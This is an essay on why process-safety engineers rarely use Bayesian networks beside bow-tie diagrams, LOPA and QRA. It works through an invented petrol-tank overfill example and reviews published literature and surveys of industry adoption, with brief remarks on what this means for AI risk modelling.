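# Why industrial process safety rarely uses Bayesian networks, and what that suggests for AI risk modelling

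## The methods: bow-ties, protection layers, quantitative risk assessment and Bayesian networks

Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants that handle hazardous materials, such as refineries, chemical works and offshore platforms. Severe accidents are rare at any one site, so an operating company cannot judge a plant's safety by counting them. Its engineers must work out in advance how an accident could happen and whether the equipment and people meant to stop it are good enough. They mostly use bow-tie diagrams, layer of protection analysis (LOPA) and quantitative risk assessment (QRA) to do this.

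Researchers have spent about 25 years recommending another method, the Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities that a computer can update when someone observes one of the variables. Bolsover and Falck remarked in *Real-time risk assessment and decision support using Bayesian networks*, a paper from the consultancy DNV GL, that the major-hazard industries had paid the method relatively little attention, although medicine, investment planning and other fields use it. It now attracts people who build AI risk models, which set out explicitly how an AI system could lead to harm and attach probabilities or sizes to the steps. They can draw on process safety's long record of how a working industry received the method.

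| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who does it | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bow-tie diagram | Causes, barriers and consequences | A picture, usually without numbers | A workshop of plant staff and engineers | Which barriers need attention, and whether to keep running when one is weak |
| LOPA | One cause, one consequence, and a failure probability for each barrier | An accident frequency, good to about a factor of ten | A plant team with a trained leader | Whether to add a barrier, and how reliable it must be |
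| QRA | Failure data, site layout, weather, physical models | Frequency and harm of accidents across a site | Specialists, often consultants | Where to build, and what to tell a regulator about risk to neighbours |
| Bayesian network | Variables, the links between them, and a table of probabilities for each | A probability for every variable, revised with each observation | A modeller working with subject experts | In most proposals, daily decisions as plant conditions change |

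### An invented tank

A hypothetical petrol storage tank has a gauge that signals the control system to stop filling. The gauge fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years on average, and the tank then keeps filling. An alarm sounds so that control-room staff can close the inlet valve, but they miss the alarm with probability 0.1. An automatic trip, which cuts off the flow, fails with probability 0.01. If the staff miss the alarm and the trip fails, the tank overflows, and the spilled petrol ignites with probability 0.1.

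The alarm response and the trip are barriers, the industry's word for equipment, a procedure or a human action meant to stop an accident or limit its harm. The figures 0.1 and 0.01 are their probabilities of failure on demand, the chance that a barrier does not work when needed. In this example, the alarm and the trip each have their own sensor, separate from the gauge.

Engineers have long drawn such cases as fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, joining them with AND and OR gates. For the tank, an AND gate joins the gauge failure, the missed alarm and the failed trip, because petrol spills only if all three happen. An event tree starts from a first failure and works forward to its possible outcomes, splitting in two at each barrier. With 0.1 gauge failures a year, the staff stop the filling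 0.09 times a year and the trip stops it 0.0099 times. Petrol spills without burning 0.00009 times a year and burns 0.00001 times.

### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie shows the causes and consequences of an accident in one diagram. For the tank, the centre is labelled "petrol overflows". Engineers call this the top event, the moment at which the plant loses control of the hazard. The cause, "level gauge fails", is on the left, and the line from it to the centre passes through two boxes, "staff respond to alarm" and "automatic trip". Lines on the right lead from the centre to "fire" and "polluted ground", passing through any barriers the site has against those outcomes, such as a wall around the tank to hold the spill or a ban on ignition sources nearby. A real tank would have more causes on the left, each with its own line.

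Most of the skill in drawing a bow-tie lies in deciding what counts as a barrier. *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (Johnson, Manton and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a drilling contractor's diagram with 20 barriers before the top event and 32 after it, and warns that such a picture gives managers a false sense of security. The book requires a barrier to be effective, independent and auditable, where effective means able to stop the sequence completely. An active barrier therefore has to detect, decide and act, so a shut-off valve counts only in combination with a sensor and a logic unit. These criteria usually leave between one and five barriers on each line from a cause. Training, inspection and permits to work do not count as barriers, because they keep barriers working but do not stop the sequence themselves. Weaknesses that can make a barrier fail go on side branches, as "degradation factors".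 In the book's tank-overfill example, the trip fails because nobody saw the need for it, nobody tests it, or maintenance staff put it back into service wrongly.

A team produces the diagram in a workshop, and staff use it mainly afterwards. Johnson and colleagues describe regular review meetings where operations, maintenance and engineering staff go through the barriers and ask which are working, whether it is safe to continue, and what temporary measures the plant needs. They advise marking a barrier's condition with a colour. Some companies tried numerical scores for this but gave them up.

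The industry's guide to bow-ties, *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), presents the method as qualitative. The guide is by the Energy Institute and the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-funded body within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). Academic authors often use the word differently. *Dynamic Safety Analysis using Advanced Approaches* (Khakzad Rostami, 2012), a doctoral thesis that makes a detailed case for Bayesian networks in process plants, defines a bow-tie as a fault tree joined to an event tree, with a probability on every event. Research papers that compare "the bow-tie" with a Bayesian network are therefore usually comparing two calculations, whereas the bow-tie used in a control room may contain no numbers. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram* guidance points out that the unquantified version gives no framework for judging whether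 the safeguards are sufficient.

Accounts of the bow-tie's origin differ. The Chemical Engineer's *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams* traces it to the cause-consequence diagrams of the 1970s and credits David Gill of ICI, the British chemical company, with the method and the name. IChemE's *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues*, a history that draws on engineers' recollections, reports that a colleague saw Gill present it on a company course in 1975 and that Gill's paper went into the 1979 course notes. Other accounts, including the UK government notice *BowTie*, trace it to a 1979 lecture at the University of Queensland. That looks like a mix-up, because according to the IChemE history the university's staff received ICI's notes only in 2007. The bow-tie came into wide use after the 1988 disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, after which Shell made the method its company standard.

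### Layer of protection analysis

LOPA supplies the missing judgement of sufficiency, in the simplest arithmetic that will do. It normally follows a hazard study, in which a team has gone through the plant's drawings and listed what could go wrong. AIChE's *LOPA* describes the unit of analysis as a single pair of cause and consequence. King (2015), in *LOPA*, sets out four steps: identify the hazardous event, the causes that could start it, the independent protection layers that could each prevent it, and any further conditions it needs, such as ignition. The team then multiplies the frequency of the cause by the probabilities along the row. For the tank:

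0.1 a year × 0.1 (alarm missed) × 0.01 (trip fails) × 0.1 (ignition) = 0.00001 a year

That is one fire in 100,000 years. The operating company compares this frequency with its own target for accidents of that severity. If the target for a fatal fire is 1 in 100,000 a year, the tank just meets it. If several causes lead to the same event, each has its own row and the team adds up their frequencies.

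Engineers also run the same calculation backwards to decide how reliable the trip must be. Without the trip, the tank would burn 0.001 times a year, a hundred times the tolerable rate, so the trip must fail no more than once in a hundred demands. Engineers turn that requirement into a safety integrity level, the grade of reliability to which they must design and maintain the trip. Many companies first adopted LOPA to make this decision. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, recall that draft standards in the mid-1990s would have imposed a minimum grade of trip for a given consequence, with little regard to the other barriers in place. Some of the method's originators, including Bridges and Dowell, needed a way to show that a plant already had enough protection. CCPS's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), the first textbook on the method,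 gives other reasons for adopting it: companies had sometimes settled the number of barriers by emotional appeal or by who argued loudest, and they wanted a screening tool that would reduce the number of cases needing a full QRA. Bridges and colleagues think that engineers have now performed several million LOPAs.

The arithmetic holds only if the team follows strict rules, the most important of which is that the barriers must be independent. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.01 assumes that a missed alarm does not change the chance that the trip will work. If the two shared a sensor, one fault could disable both, and the true probability of both failing would be higher than the product. Bridges and colleagues therefore forbid teams from counting the same work group twice in one scenario. They require a fault tree or an event tree instead of LOPA when barriers are not independent.

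Teams usually start with numbers from published tables, but they have to show that those numbers fit their own plant. King describes an assessment that gave an alarm the customary 0.1 probability of failure, for an event that could have killed up to 16 people. The alarm manual listed a few valves to check but no action that would stop the temperature rising, and it classed the consequence of ignoring the alarm as small and commercial. Staff had only a few minutes to act before it was too late. King thought 1.0 more reasonable, which gives the alarm no credit for reducing the risk. The same correction would raise the tank's fire frequency to 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the target.

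A barrier's failure probability must also cover everything that could stop it from working. Several companies found that their relief valves failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time, but that somebody had left the isolation valve beside them shut between 1% and 4% of the time. Bridges and colleagues report that the committee writing the industry guideline therefore set the failure probability of the whole assembly at 10% until a site could prove that its own was lower.

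### Quantitative risk assessment

LOPA estimates only the frequency of one kind of accident, whose severity the team has judged in advance. A QRA also calculates severity, and covers the many accidents a site could have. Its analysts choose a set of possible releases, assign each a frequency, and use an event tree to trace how it could ignite and escalate. They then use physical models to estimate how far the heat, blast or toxic gas would reach, and count the people within that area.

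For the tank, the analysts would start with the spill, which has a frequency of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000 a year. They would work out how much petrol escapes before someone stops the pump, how far it spreads, how much evaporates and where the wind takes the vapour. A spill that ignites at once burns as a pool. Vapour that drifts before igniting can burn as a flash fire over a wide area or, among closely packed equipment, explode. *Bayesian Networks for Reliability and Risk Analysis*, a lecture by Ahmed at the Politecnico di Milano, illustrates such a tree with example figures for a gas-plant separator. In the example, 8% of releases ignite, half of them immediately, and one in ten delayed ignitions happens in a congested area. Out of 1,000 releases, 40 therefore burn at once as jet or pool fires, 36 become flash fires and 4 explode.

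The last step converts the frequency of fires into a risk of death. Suppose, continuing the invented example, that a worker spends a tenth of the year within reach of the tank fire and would have a 50% chance of dying if it happened then. The tank adds 0.00001 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 in 2 million, to that worker's yearly risk of death. Adding up the risks from every release gives the risk at each point on and around the site, which a company or regulator can compare with a limit. ICI completed a QRA of its whole Botany site in Sydney in 1987 to answer questions of this kind. IChemE records that residents had raised concerns and the regulator wanted detailed information on the risk to the public and to a nearby shopping centre.

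This much modelling takes specialists and time, and the effort is spread unevenly. In the experience of Bolsover and Falck, most QRA studies concentrate on the right-hand side of the bow-tie and are weak on the left. Many take the frequency of the top event from industry averages. A QRA of the tank done that way would use a single average figure for overfilled petrol tanks instead of modelling the gauge, the alarm and the trip. A planner could still use the result to decide how close to build houses, but the site manager could not use it to work out how much a failed trip changes the risk this week, because the trip is not in the model.

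### Bayesian networks

Bolsover and Falck proposed a Bayesian network for that last kind of question. These networks are named after Thomas Bayes, who devised a rule in the eighteenth century for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Networks large enough to be useful became practical only with modern computers and efficient algorithms.

A Bayesian network for the tank starts with six variables, each with two states: gauge (working or failed), staff response (made or missed), trip (working or failed), spill (yes or no), ignition source (present or absent) and fire (yes or no). Arrows run from the gauge, the staff response and the trip to the spill, and from the spill and the ignition source to the fire. An arrow means that the state of the first variable, the "parent", affects the probabilities of the second variable's states.

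One adjustment comes first. A network handles probabilities and cannot compute frequencies, as Bolsover and Falck caution, so "0.1 failures a year" has to become "a 0.1 chance of failure during a year". For rare events the two are nearly the same. (With failures at a steady random rate, the exact chance is 0.095.)

Each variable then gets a conditional probability table, which lists the variable's probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. The gauge has no parents, so its table needs only one line, with a probability of 0.1 for failed and 0.9 for working. The spill has three parents with two states each, so its table has eight lines. The probability of a spill is 1 in the line where all three parents have failed and 0 in the other seven. The fire's table needs four lines. Each additional two-state parent doubles the length of a table, which matters a good deal in larger models.

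The diagram and the tables together fix the probability of any complete state of affairs. In general notation, for variables X₁ to Xₙ,

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

where the upright bar means "given". For the fire this is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1, which is again 1 in 100,000. The two 1s come from the tables for the spill and the fire.

Now let a test show that the trip is dead. Someone sets that variable to "failed", and the computer revises the rest: the chance of a fire this year rises to 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. This is reasoning from cause to effect, and anyone could match it in LOPA by writing 1 in place of 0.01. Reasoning from effect to cause is harder to match. It uses Bayes' rule,

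P(cause | effect) = P(effect | cause) × P(cause) ÷ P(effect)

For the tank, the result is trivial because only one combination of failures produces a spill. Anyone who sees petrol on the ground knows that the gauge, the staff response and the trip have all failed.

Bolsover and Falck give a small example of reasoning backward from a failure to the competence of the person responsible, in this case the engineer who looks after the drilling mud, the heavy fluid that holds back the pressure in an oil well. The engineer is competent with probability 0.8. A competent engineer makes a critical error in the mix with probability 0.003, and the reported overall figure of 0.0044 implies 0.01 for a poor one, since 0.8 × 0.003 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0044. The engineer must also respond when fluid from the reservoir pushes into the well. The probability of failing to do so is about 0.001 for a competent engineer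 and 0.0018 when the engineer's competence is unknown. If the engineer does fail, the probability that they are competent falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.001 ÷ 0.0018, or about 0.44. In a larger network, that revision would also change the estimates for every other task that depends on the same person.

### Rewriting a tree or a bow-tie as a network

Analysts can build a network from an existing fault tree or event tree. Khakzad Rostami gives rules for the translation, taking those for fault trees from Bobbio and colleagues (2001) and those for event trees from a 2005 study of train derailment by Bearfield and Marsh. Each basic failure in a fault tree becomes a variable without parents and keeps its probability. Each gate becomes a variable whose table contains only 0s and 1s, like the table for the tank's spill. The table for an OR gate has a 1 in every line where at least one parent has failed,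 and the table for an AND gate has a 1 only in the line where all have failed.

On the event-tree side, each barrier becomes a variable with two states, "works" and "fails". An arrow joins two barriers only if the failure probability of the later one depends on whether the earlier one worked. A final variable lists the possible consequences, with "safe" added for the case in which the top event never happens. The top event links the two halves of the bow-tie.

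Converting a fault tree or bow-tie into a Bayesian network does not by itself change the results, because the computer still multiplies the same numbers along the same paths. Khakzad Rostami tested this on a system that feeds propane to a processing column, where an automatic valve and a manual one must both fail before control is lost. The fault tree and the network both gave a probability of 0.2720. A second test used a 2006 accident at a factory in Bellwood, Illinois, where flammable vapour overflowed from a heated mixing tank and ignited, killing one person and injuring two. The bow-tie had eight outcomes, with probabilities ranging from about 1 in 1,000 for an evacuation without fire to less than 2 in 100 million for the worst fire, and the network gave the same probabilities for all eight.

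The Bayesian network's results differ from the bow-tie's when someone enters an observation or adds an arrow that the bow-tie lacked. In the propane case, Khakzad Rostami entered the failure of the feed system as an observation, and the probability that a person had mishandled the manual valve rose from 0.27 to 0.73. Adding an arrow, such as one from a shared sensor to both the alarm and the trip, also changes the probabilities calculated forward from causes to consequences, and someone has to fill in a table of probabilities that the bow-tie didn't need.

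## How much is published and how much is used

Researchers have published well over a hundred Bayesian networks for process plants, but there is much less evidence that plants have run them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which recommends the networks for AI risk models, includes the chemical industry among the fields where people have used them effectively. Its example from industrial plants is a 2013 research model of domino effects, in which a small failure in one unit grows into a major disaster. A paper like that shows that somebody could build the model, but it doesn't establish that any plant ever ran it.

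### The literature

Weber, Medina-Oliva and colleagues (2012) made an early count in *Overview on Bayesian networks applications for dependability, risk analysis and maintenance areas*. They selected 200 references on risk analysis, maintenance and dependability (roughly, whether equipment works when it should) from a database of 7,000 on Bayesian networks. The number rose over the decade they covered. The 200 references cover more than process plants, though, and the paper was in an open archive by December 2010, so the count predates most of the process safety work.

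For *Applications of Bayesian networks in Chemical and Process Industries* (2019), Zerrouki, Estrada-Lugo and colleagues searched Google Scholar, ResearchGate and two other databases for Bayesian networks together with terms such as "chemical plants" and "process safety". They found 160 journal articles from 2006 to 2018. The number of articles per year rose sharply after 2012 and peaked in 2018, the last year they covered. They left out book chapters and conference papers, so they will have missed some work by engineers in industry, who sometimes present at conferences, as Bolsover and Falck did.

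A few research groups account for much of the total. An article with authors in two countries counts once for each country in these figures:

| Country | Articles, 2006–2018 | Share from a single group |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 70 | More than 86%, Memorial University of Newfoundland |
| China | 29 | Not reported |
| Netherlands | 26 | All, Delft University of Technology |
| Australia | 25 | 84%, Australian Maritime College, University of Tasmania |

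The Newfoundland group therefore contributed to about 60 of the 160 articles. Zerrouki and colleagues attribute Canada's lead to the size of its oil and gas industry and to government concern about safety after the loss of an offshore drilling rig. A simpler explanation seems to be that one group was very productive. Citations are also concentrated. Khakzad, whose thesis set out the rules for turning trees and bow-ties into networks, was first author of more than half of the most-cited papers, including a 2011 comparison of Bayesian networks with fault trees that had over 300 citations.

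Many of the 160 articles start from a fault tree, an event tree or a bow-tie and convert it into a Bayesian network. Zerrouki and colleagues suggest that this may show a migration from bow-ties to a more flexible method. If so, it is a migration among people who write papers. The review sorts articles by year, journal, application, type of network and country, but not by whether a company used the model.

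For *Risk assessment methods for process safety, process security and resilience*, Ab Rahim, Reniers and colleagues (2024) searched two large journal indexes for risk and resilience assessment in the process industries. They didn't name any method in the search, so the results can show how Bayesian networks rank beside other methods, which a search for "Bayesian network" can't. The search, in March 2023, returned 713 records, from which they kept 89 articles published between 2000 and 2022. Bayesian networks were among the five main techniques in the process safety articles, along with fault trees, bow-ties, LOPA and HAZOP, the hazard and operability study that usually comes before LOPA.

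That ranking is weak evidence of what plants use. Ab Rahim and colleagues list five papers as main references for Bayesian networks and only three for LOPA, although engineers have performed millions of LOPAs. Journals have little reason to publish another routine LOPA, but a new network for a familiar accident counts as research. Ab Rahim and colleagues warn that academic literature may not reflect industry trends. They still infer from the same 89 articles that industry broadly prefers semi-quantitative methods, a class in which they include both LOPA and Bayesian networks.

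Academic interest has continued since then. *Risk assessment and key factors analysis of confined space operation*, which uses a Bayesian network, appeared in December 2025 in the *Journal of Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, one of the field's main journals. Ahmed lectured on the method in Milan that April.

### DNV's search for its own users

The most detailed evidence on practice comes from DNV, the Norwegian risk consultancy that became DNV GL. In 2013 the group that steered its risk services wanted to know where the firm had used Bayesian networks, how well they had worked and whether to use them more. Næss and Hanea (2013) wrote *Bayesian Networks in DNV*, a draft dated October, to answer those questions.

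They began with a list of names from a project already under way, searched the company intranet and contacted the people they found. They sent each person a questionnaire, which also asked who else had used the method. In a firm with staff in more than 100 countries, the search found about 20 people who had come across Bayesian networks in their work. Twelve of them answered the questionnaire or met the project team.

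Even those twelve were not all practitioners in process safety. Three named no DNV project in which they had used a network. Two of these had academic experience, and the third had only proposed using the method. Four others had worked on ship navigation safety. Of the remaining five, one had used the networks to analyse project risks. The experience of the eight or so people who did not take part is unknown.

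A few years earlier, DNV's research department had run a project that concluded that Bayesian networks were the future of risk analysis. Næss and Hanea report that the firm's risk services did not go on to use them widely. Activity among the people they reached seems to have picked up in the early to mid 2000s and faded towards the end of the decade, until new development projects revived it. Weber and colleagues found that the number of papers grew over much of the same period.

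The study is not a complete count, even within DNV, because the search depended partly on who knew whom, found nobody in Asia, and left out the GL group, with which DNV was then merging. Næss and Hanea also counted people rather than projects, so their figures can't be used to calculate the share of risk studies that used Bayesian networks. They could not establish whether DNV's direct competitors used the networks widely. They knew of one competing method that included Bayesian networks, developed mainly by the consultancy Safetec and the University of Stavanger, and the oil company Statoil had shown interest in it.

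Still, DNV is a likely place to find users, because it sold risk studies, employed specialists in Bayesian networks, and had free software available. If the method was rare there, it was probably even rarer inside operating companies, which often hire consultants for this kind of work.

In 2014 Bolsover and Falck, writing outside the firm's internal documents, also reported that the oil and gas industry had not widely adopted Bayesian networks for assessing major accident hazards. They cited one study of a gas explosion hazard and another of well control as examples of limited use, and mentioned DNV GL's own work on pipeline corrosion. Their account does not independently confirm the DNV study, because Bolsover was on the project team and answered the survey, and the draft's title page lists Bolsover as verifier and Falck as approver. They were also presenting a new tool, which gave them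 some reason to stress that others had neglected the method.

Weber, an academic, also concedes in *Benefits of Bayesian Network Models* (2016) that industry has not fully accepted the method, despite the large number of publications, and says that engineers doubt whether the models and their estimates are valid. The concession carries some weight because Weber led the 2012 review and had good reason to report industrial success if there were much of it.

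### What companies and consultants report using

Operating companies occasionally describe how they choose their methods. In *Beyond HAZOP and LOPA* (Chastain, Devlin and colleagues, 2016), four chemical companies, BASF, Celanese, Dow and Eastman, explain when each goes beyond the routine methods. The paper cites a 1994 book for the estimate that HAZOP and "what-if" reviews may make up as much as 80% of a company's process hazard analysis. For harder cases, it lists fault trees, event trees, QRA, failure mode and effects analysis (which examines how each part of a system could fail) and human reliability analysis (which estimates the chance of human error).

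Chastain and colleagues do not mention Bayesian networks in their summary, although its subject is what to do when LOPA is not enough. This omission is only suggestive, because they were giving examples, and a summary covering four companies could easily leave out a method that one of them used occasionally.

Kazarians (2017) gave a similar account at PSAM, a conference for specialists in probabilistic safety assessment. The talk described four decades of change in the process industry's methods and listed HAZOP, LOPA and the risk matrix, a grid that plots likelihood against severity. This too was an overview, so it would not necessarily mention every method in occasional use.

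*This question was posted elsewhere…*, from the consultancy Process Improvement Institute, estimates that a good team can judge 950 to 980 of every 1,000 hazardous scenarios with HAZOP and similar qualitative methods. LOPA can help with the rest, and about 1 scenario in 10,000 needs a QRA. This is one firm's undated opinion, and the firm admits that its view of QRA may be contrarian. Companies also produce more QRAs than they need, because others often require them. But if the estimate is roughly right, replacing every necessary QRA with a Bayesian network would affect only a tiny share of scenarios. Bayesian networks would be heavily used only if companies also applied them elsewhere, such as in the daily operating decisions that Bolsover and Falck had in mind.

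More recent surveys by software companies asked about other things. In October 2020 Gexcon, which sells QRA software, surveyed 176 people from what it calls its communities. According to its report, *Understanding how Quantitative Risk Assessments are perceived and used*, most engineers, safety experts and plant staff used a commercial tool for QRA, generally to comply with regulations. About 77% of respondents were satisfied or very satisfied with QRA as a reliable measure of safety risk.

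More than 80% also thought it important to maintain a "live" view of risk throughout a plant's life. Advocates of Bayesian networks could take that as a sign of demand, since frequent updating is one of the networks' main benefits. But Gexcon's account of the results does not mention the networks, so it is unclear whether the respondents had tried one, rejected one or never heard of them. Respondents who already use QRA and have ties to a QRA vendor are also likely to think better of it than the industry as a whole.

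Sphera's *The Confidence Gap* (2025) is less helpful. It presents the latest results of a process safety survey that the software company has run for ten years, including questions on live data and AI. The share of organisations very confident in managing major accident hazards fell from 35% in 2024 to 27% in 2025. The fall may reflect the state of the industry, but it doesn't show which risk methods the organisations use. The questions on live data don't show this either, because a live feed could update a Bayesian network or just trigger a warning on a dashboard.

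A 2018 industry survey has the same limitation. Hydrocarbon Engineering reported that 84% of respondents said their organisations used asset or maintenance management systems for process safety and operational risk, and that 66% used environmental, health and safety software. Either type of software could contain a simple scoring scheme or an elaborate probability model.

### What the evidence supports

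Nobody appears to have published a census of the risk methods that operating companies use. The best evidence on practice dates from 2013 to 2017, and the newer surveys could not have detected a rise in the use of Bayesian networks since then. Some use may also go unreported. DNV kept the name of one client's platform confidential even in its own draft study. Its first demonstration tool for blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) hid the full network behind buttons and scrollbars. An engineer could use such a tool without thinking of it as a Bayesian network, and so not report it in a survey.

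We can still be fairly confident that Bayesian networks were not a routine method in process safety by the mid-2010s. Their advocates could point to only a handful of industrial uses, and a consultancy that searched among its own staff found about 20 people with any exposure to them. But the evidence doesn't show whether the networks appear in one risk study in a hundred or one in ten thousand, or whether their use has grown in the past decade.

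## The case that industry should adopt Bayesian networks

Advocates of Bayesian networks make complaints about the older methods that many of those methods' users would recognise. In *Bayesian networks make LOPA more effective, QRA more transparent and flexible*, Pasman and Rogers (2013) argue that QRA is an ideal way to map risk in principle, but in practice takes so much time, money and data that it is a last resort. Its calculations are also hard to follow, and it gives analysts little room to try out other scenarios or barriers. LOPA is simpler and more popular, but a team using it concentrates on particular scenarios and may miss a credible accident. Pasman and Rogers propose using Bayesian networks to improve both methods. An analyst can enter single failure probabilities, as in LOPA, or a range of values where the data are uncertain.

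The case for Bayesian networks is stronger for calculating risk than for identifying scenarios, because a network can't include a variable nobody has thought of. Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte developed the argument about calculation in papers of 2011 and 2013, which Khakzad Rostami's thesis reprints. They and later authors argue that conventional calculations treat failures as independent, ignore the plant's present condition, leave out human and organisational causes, and give engineers no way to learn from evidence.

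### Barriers that fail together

The LOPA for the petrol tank multiplied the probability of a missed alarm, 0.1, by the probability of a failed trip, 0.01. Suppose now that both depend on maintenance, which is good with probability 0.9 and poor with probability 0.1. Under poor maintenance the trip sticks more often, and the alarm sounds falsely so often that staff stop reacting to it. The alarm response fails with probability 0.05 when maintenance is good and 0.55 when it is poor. The trip fails with probability 0.005 or 0.055. The averages are still 0.1 and 0.01, so the LOPA would look exactly the same. But the probability that both fail is now

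0.9 × 0.05 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.055 = 0.00325

instead of 0.001. The tank burns 0.0000325 times a year, or once in about 31,000 years, and misses its target by a factor of 3.25. Neither barrier is any worse on average. They have simply become more likely to fail at the same time, and 93% of the double failures happen when maintenance is poor.

In Britain, an error of that size could matter legally, because companies must show that they have reduced risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *Quantified Risk and Uncertainty Analysis* (Ahmed, 2017), written by a safety assessor at the nuclear company Sellafield Ltd, argues that QRAs must therefore be accurate and robust. It presents Bayesian networks as an emerging technique for estimating likelihoods to support a QRA.

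*Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* (Jin and Summers, 2016) restates LOPA's independence rule, but the rule only helps if the team notices the shared cause, and a shared sensor is easier to spot on a drawing than shared bad maintenance. *Analysing Dependent Failures in a Bayesian Belief Network* (Konovessis, He and colleagues, 2019) suggests using a network to break shared causes down into categories such as maintenance, design and environment. The tank's maintenance variable represents one of these categories.

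Khakzad Rostami made the same point with a larger model, which covered blowouts during deepwater drilling. DNV also built a network tool for this hazard, called SOUL. A blowout starts with a "kick", an inflow of fluid from the reservoir into the well. Staff have to detect the kick and close the well with a stack of valves. The casing, the steel pipe that lines the well, then has to hold the pressure. A bow-tie with independent failures gave a blowout probability of 2.55 in a million.

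The network added two shared causes. The same density meter checks the drilling mud when staff mix it and again when it returns to the surface, so a broken meter could help cause a kick and also help hide it. Poor cement could make a kick more likely by letting mud escape around the casing, and could also make the casing fail. With these links, the probability rose to 4.60 in a million, 1.8 times the bow-tie's figure.

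Almost all of that increase comes from one illustrative assumption in the thesis, that poor cement raises the probability of losing mud around the casing from 0.01 to 0.1. Reworking the model with only that change makes a kick about 1.8 times as likely in the cases where the casing fails. The shared meter adds almost nothing. The example shows that a bow-tie can understate risk, but not by how much real bow-ties do so.

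Dependence can also lower the risk. Khakzad Rostami added an alarm to the propane feed system, which has an automatic and a manual valve, to warn staff when the automatic valve fails. Staff fail to close the manual valve with probability 0.01 after a correct alarm, 0.07 after a false one and 1 if no alarm sounds. Khakzad Rostami chose these figures to keep the overall probability of human failure at 0.27. Yet the probability of losing control falls from 0.27 to 0.12, because staff now leave the manual valve open mainly when the automatic one is working, which does no harm. Assuming independence would overstate this risk by more than a factor of two.

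Some advocates understate how well older methods can handle dependence. In *Application of Bayesian Networks to Quantitative Assessment of Safety Barriers' Performance*, Villa and Cozzani (2016) say that event trees cannot represent conditional dependence, but later accept that an event tree can let one barrier's failure depend on an earlier barrier's. An analyst could also get the tank's 0.00325 from an event tree by making maintenance the first branch.

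The better argument for the network is that it can handle many shared causes at once. With ten shared causes, each either good or bad, an event tree would have 1,024 branches before it reached the first barrier. A network would need ten more variables, and its probability tables would stay short as long as each barrier depended on only two or three of them. *Process accident model considering dependency among contributory factors* (2016) proposes a compromise that keeps fault and event trees for the sequence of an accident and uses a Bayesian network for the interactions among its causes.

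### The plant's condition today

The advocates' best factual evidence comes from Norwegian offshore operations. *Activity-based risk analysis for process plant operations* (Haugen, Edwin and colleagues, 2016) reports that more than half of the gas leaks on the Norwegian continental shelf involved operations or maintenance staff working on the plant. In the standard QRA, however, leak frequency depended only on the quantity of equipment. Two platforms with identical pipework would therefore get the same leak frequency even if staff on one opened the pipework ten times as often.

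The standard figure may be right as an average, since the historical leak frequencies behind it include leaks that people caused, but nobody can use it to tell a busy week from a quiet one. Haugen and colleagues trace the problem to QRA's origin as a design tool. Designers can change the layout but have to assume an average year of operation, whereas a running plant has a fixed layout and work that changes from day to day. The Norwegian industry tried hard to use QRA for daily decisions anyway, with limited success.

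Haugen and colleagues propose a model built around activities. Some activities introduce a hazard, such as lifting a heavy load that could fall on process equipment. Others weaken a barrier, such as disconnecting a gas detector. Either might be acceptable alone, but an annual average doesn't show the danger of doing both on the same afternoon. Their model adds diagrams of influences, such as competence, supervision and time pressure, to event trees and fault trees. The leak figures therefore support modelling daily work, but a Bayesian network is only one way to do it. Bolsover and Falck wanted a network for the same daily decisions, and they point out that the information behind those decisions comes from several sources, some more certain than others.

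Knowing the state of maintenance greatly changes the tank's estimated fire frequency. If maintenance is good, the tank burns once in 400,000 years, which is a quarter of the tolerable rate. If it is poor, the tank burns once in about 3,300 years, or 30 times the tolerable rate. A site manager who had only the overall figure of once in 31,000 years would overestimate the risk for most of the tank's life, when maintenance is good, and greatly underestimate it when maintenance is poor.

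This criticism has some support inside an operating company. *Accounting for Safety Barriers Degradation in the Risk Assessment* (DiMaio, Scapinello and colleagues, 2021) had eight authors, five of whom worked for Eni, the Italian energy company. Eni's risk tool combines a simplified QRA with a bow-tie, and its users judge barrier reliability partly from checklists. DiMaio and colleagues object that the bow-tie does not easily account for how barriers deteriorate.

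Their network gives each barrier three states of health, high, medium and low, with a separate failure probability for each. Monitoring data or incident reports produce a performance score between 0 and 1, and a table turns the score into probabilities. A score of 0.7, for example, means a 45% chance that the barrier's health is high, 54% medium and 1% low. Experts supply the table's reference points and the failure probabilities of any barriers that lack data.

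### People and organisations

A Bayesian network can include causes that don't appear on an engineering drawing, such as poor management and human error. In *What process risks does your plant run today?*, Pasman and Knegtering (2013) complain that risk assessment concentrates on stored quantities and technical matters and overlooks the quality of management and the reliability of people. They consider LOPA and the standard that followed it a major step forward in avoiding catastrophes, but point out that accidents still happen because of maintenance defects and during start-ups and major overhauls.

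The proposed remedy uses performance indicators that many companies already collect. In one example, a chemical reactor becomes unstable about once a year. Unless staff notice an alarm or a temperature reading and turn on emergency cooling, the reactor will probably explode. Three summary indicators, for personnel, operations and maintenance, affect the chance that staff succeed. When all three are perfect, the Bayesian network gives a rate of 0.04 explosions a year. The rate rises to 0.10 when all three are at 0.9, and to 0.18 when they are at 0.75.

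The figures only illustrate how the method works, since no company would run a reactor that exploded once every 25 years even in the best case. The hard part is deciding how much a drop in an indicator from 1 to 0.9 should change the chance that someone responds to an alarm. Pasman and Knegtering gave the three indicators equal weights, but for a real plant they would ask experts to set the weights.

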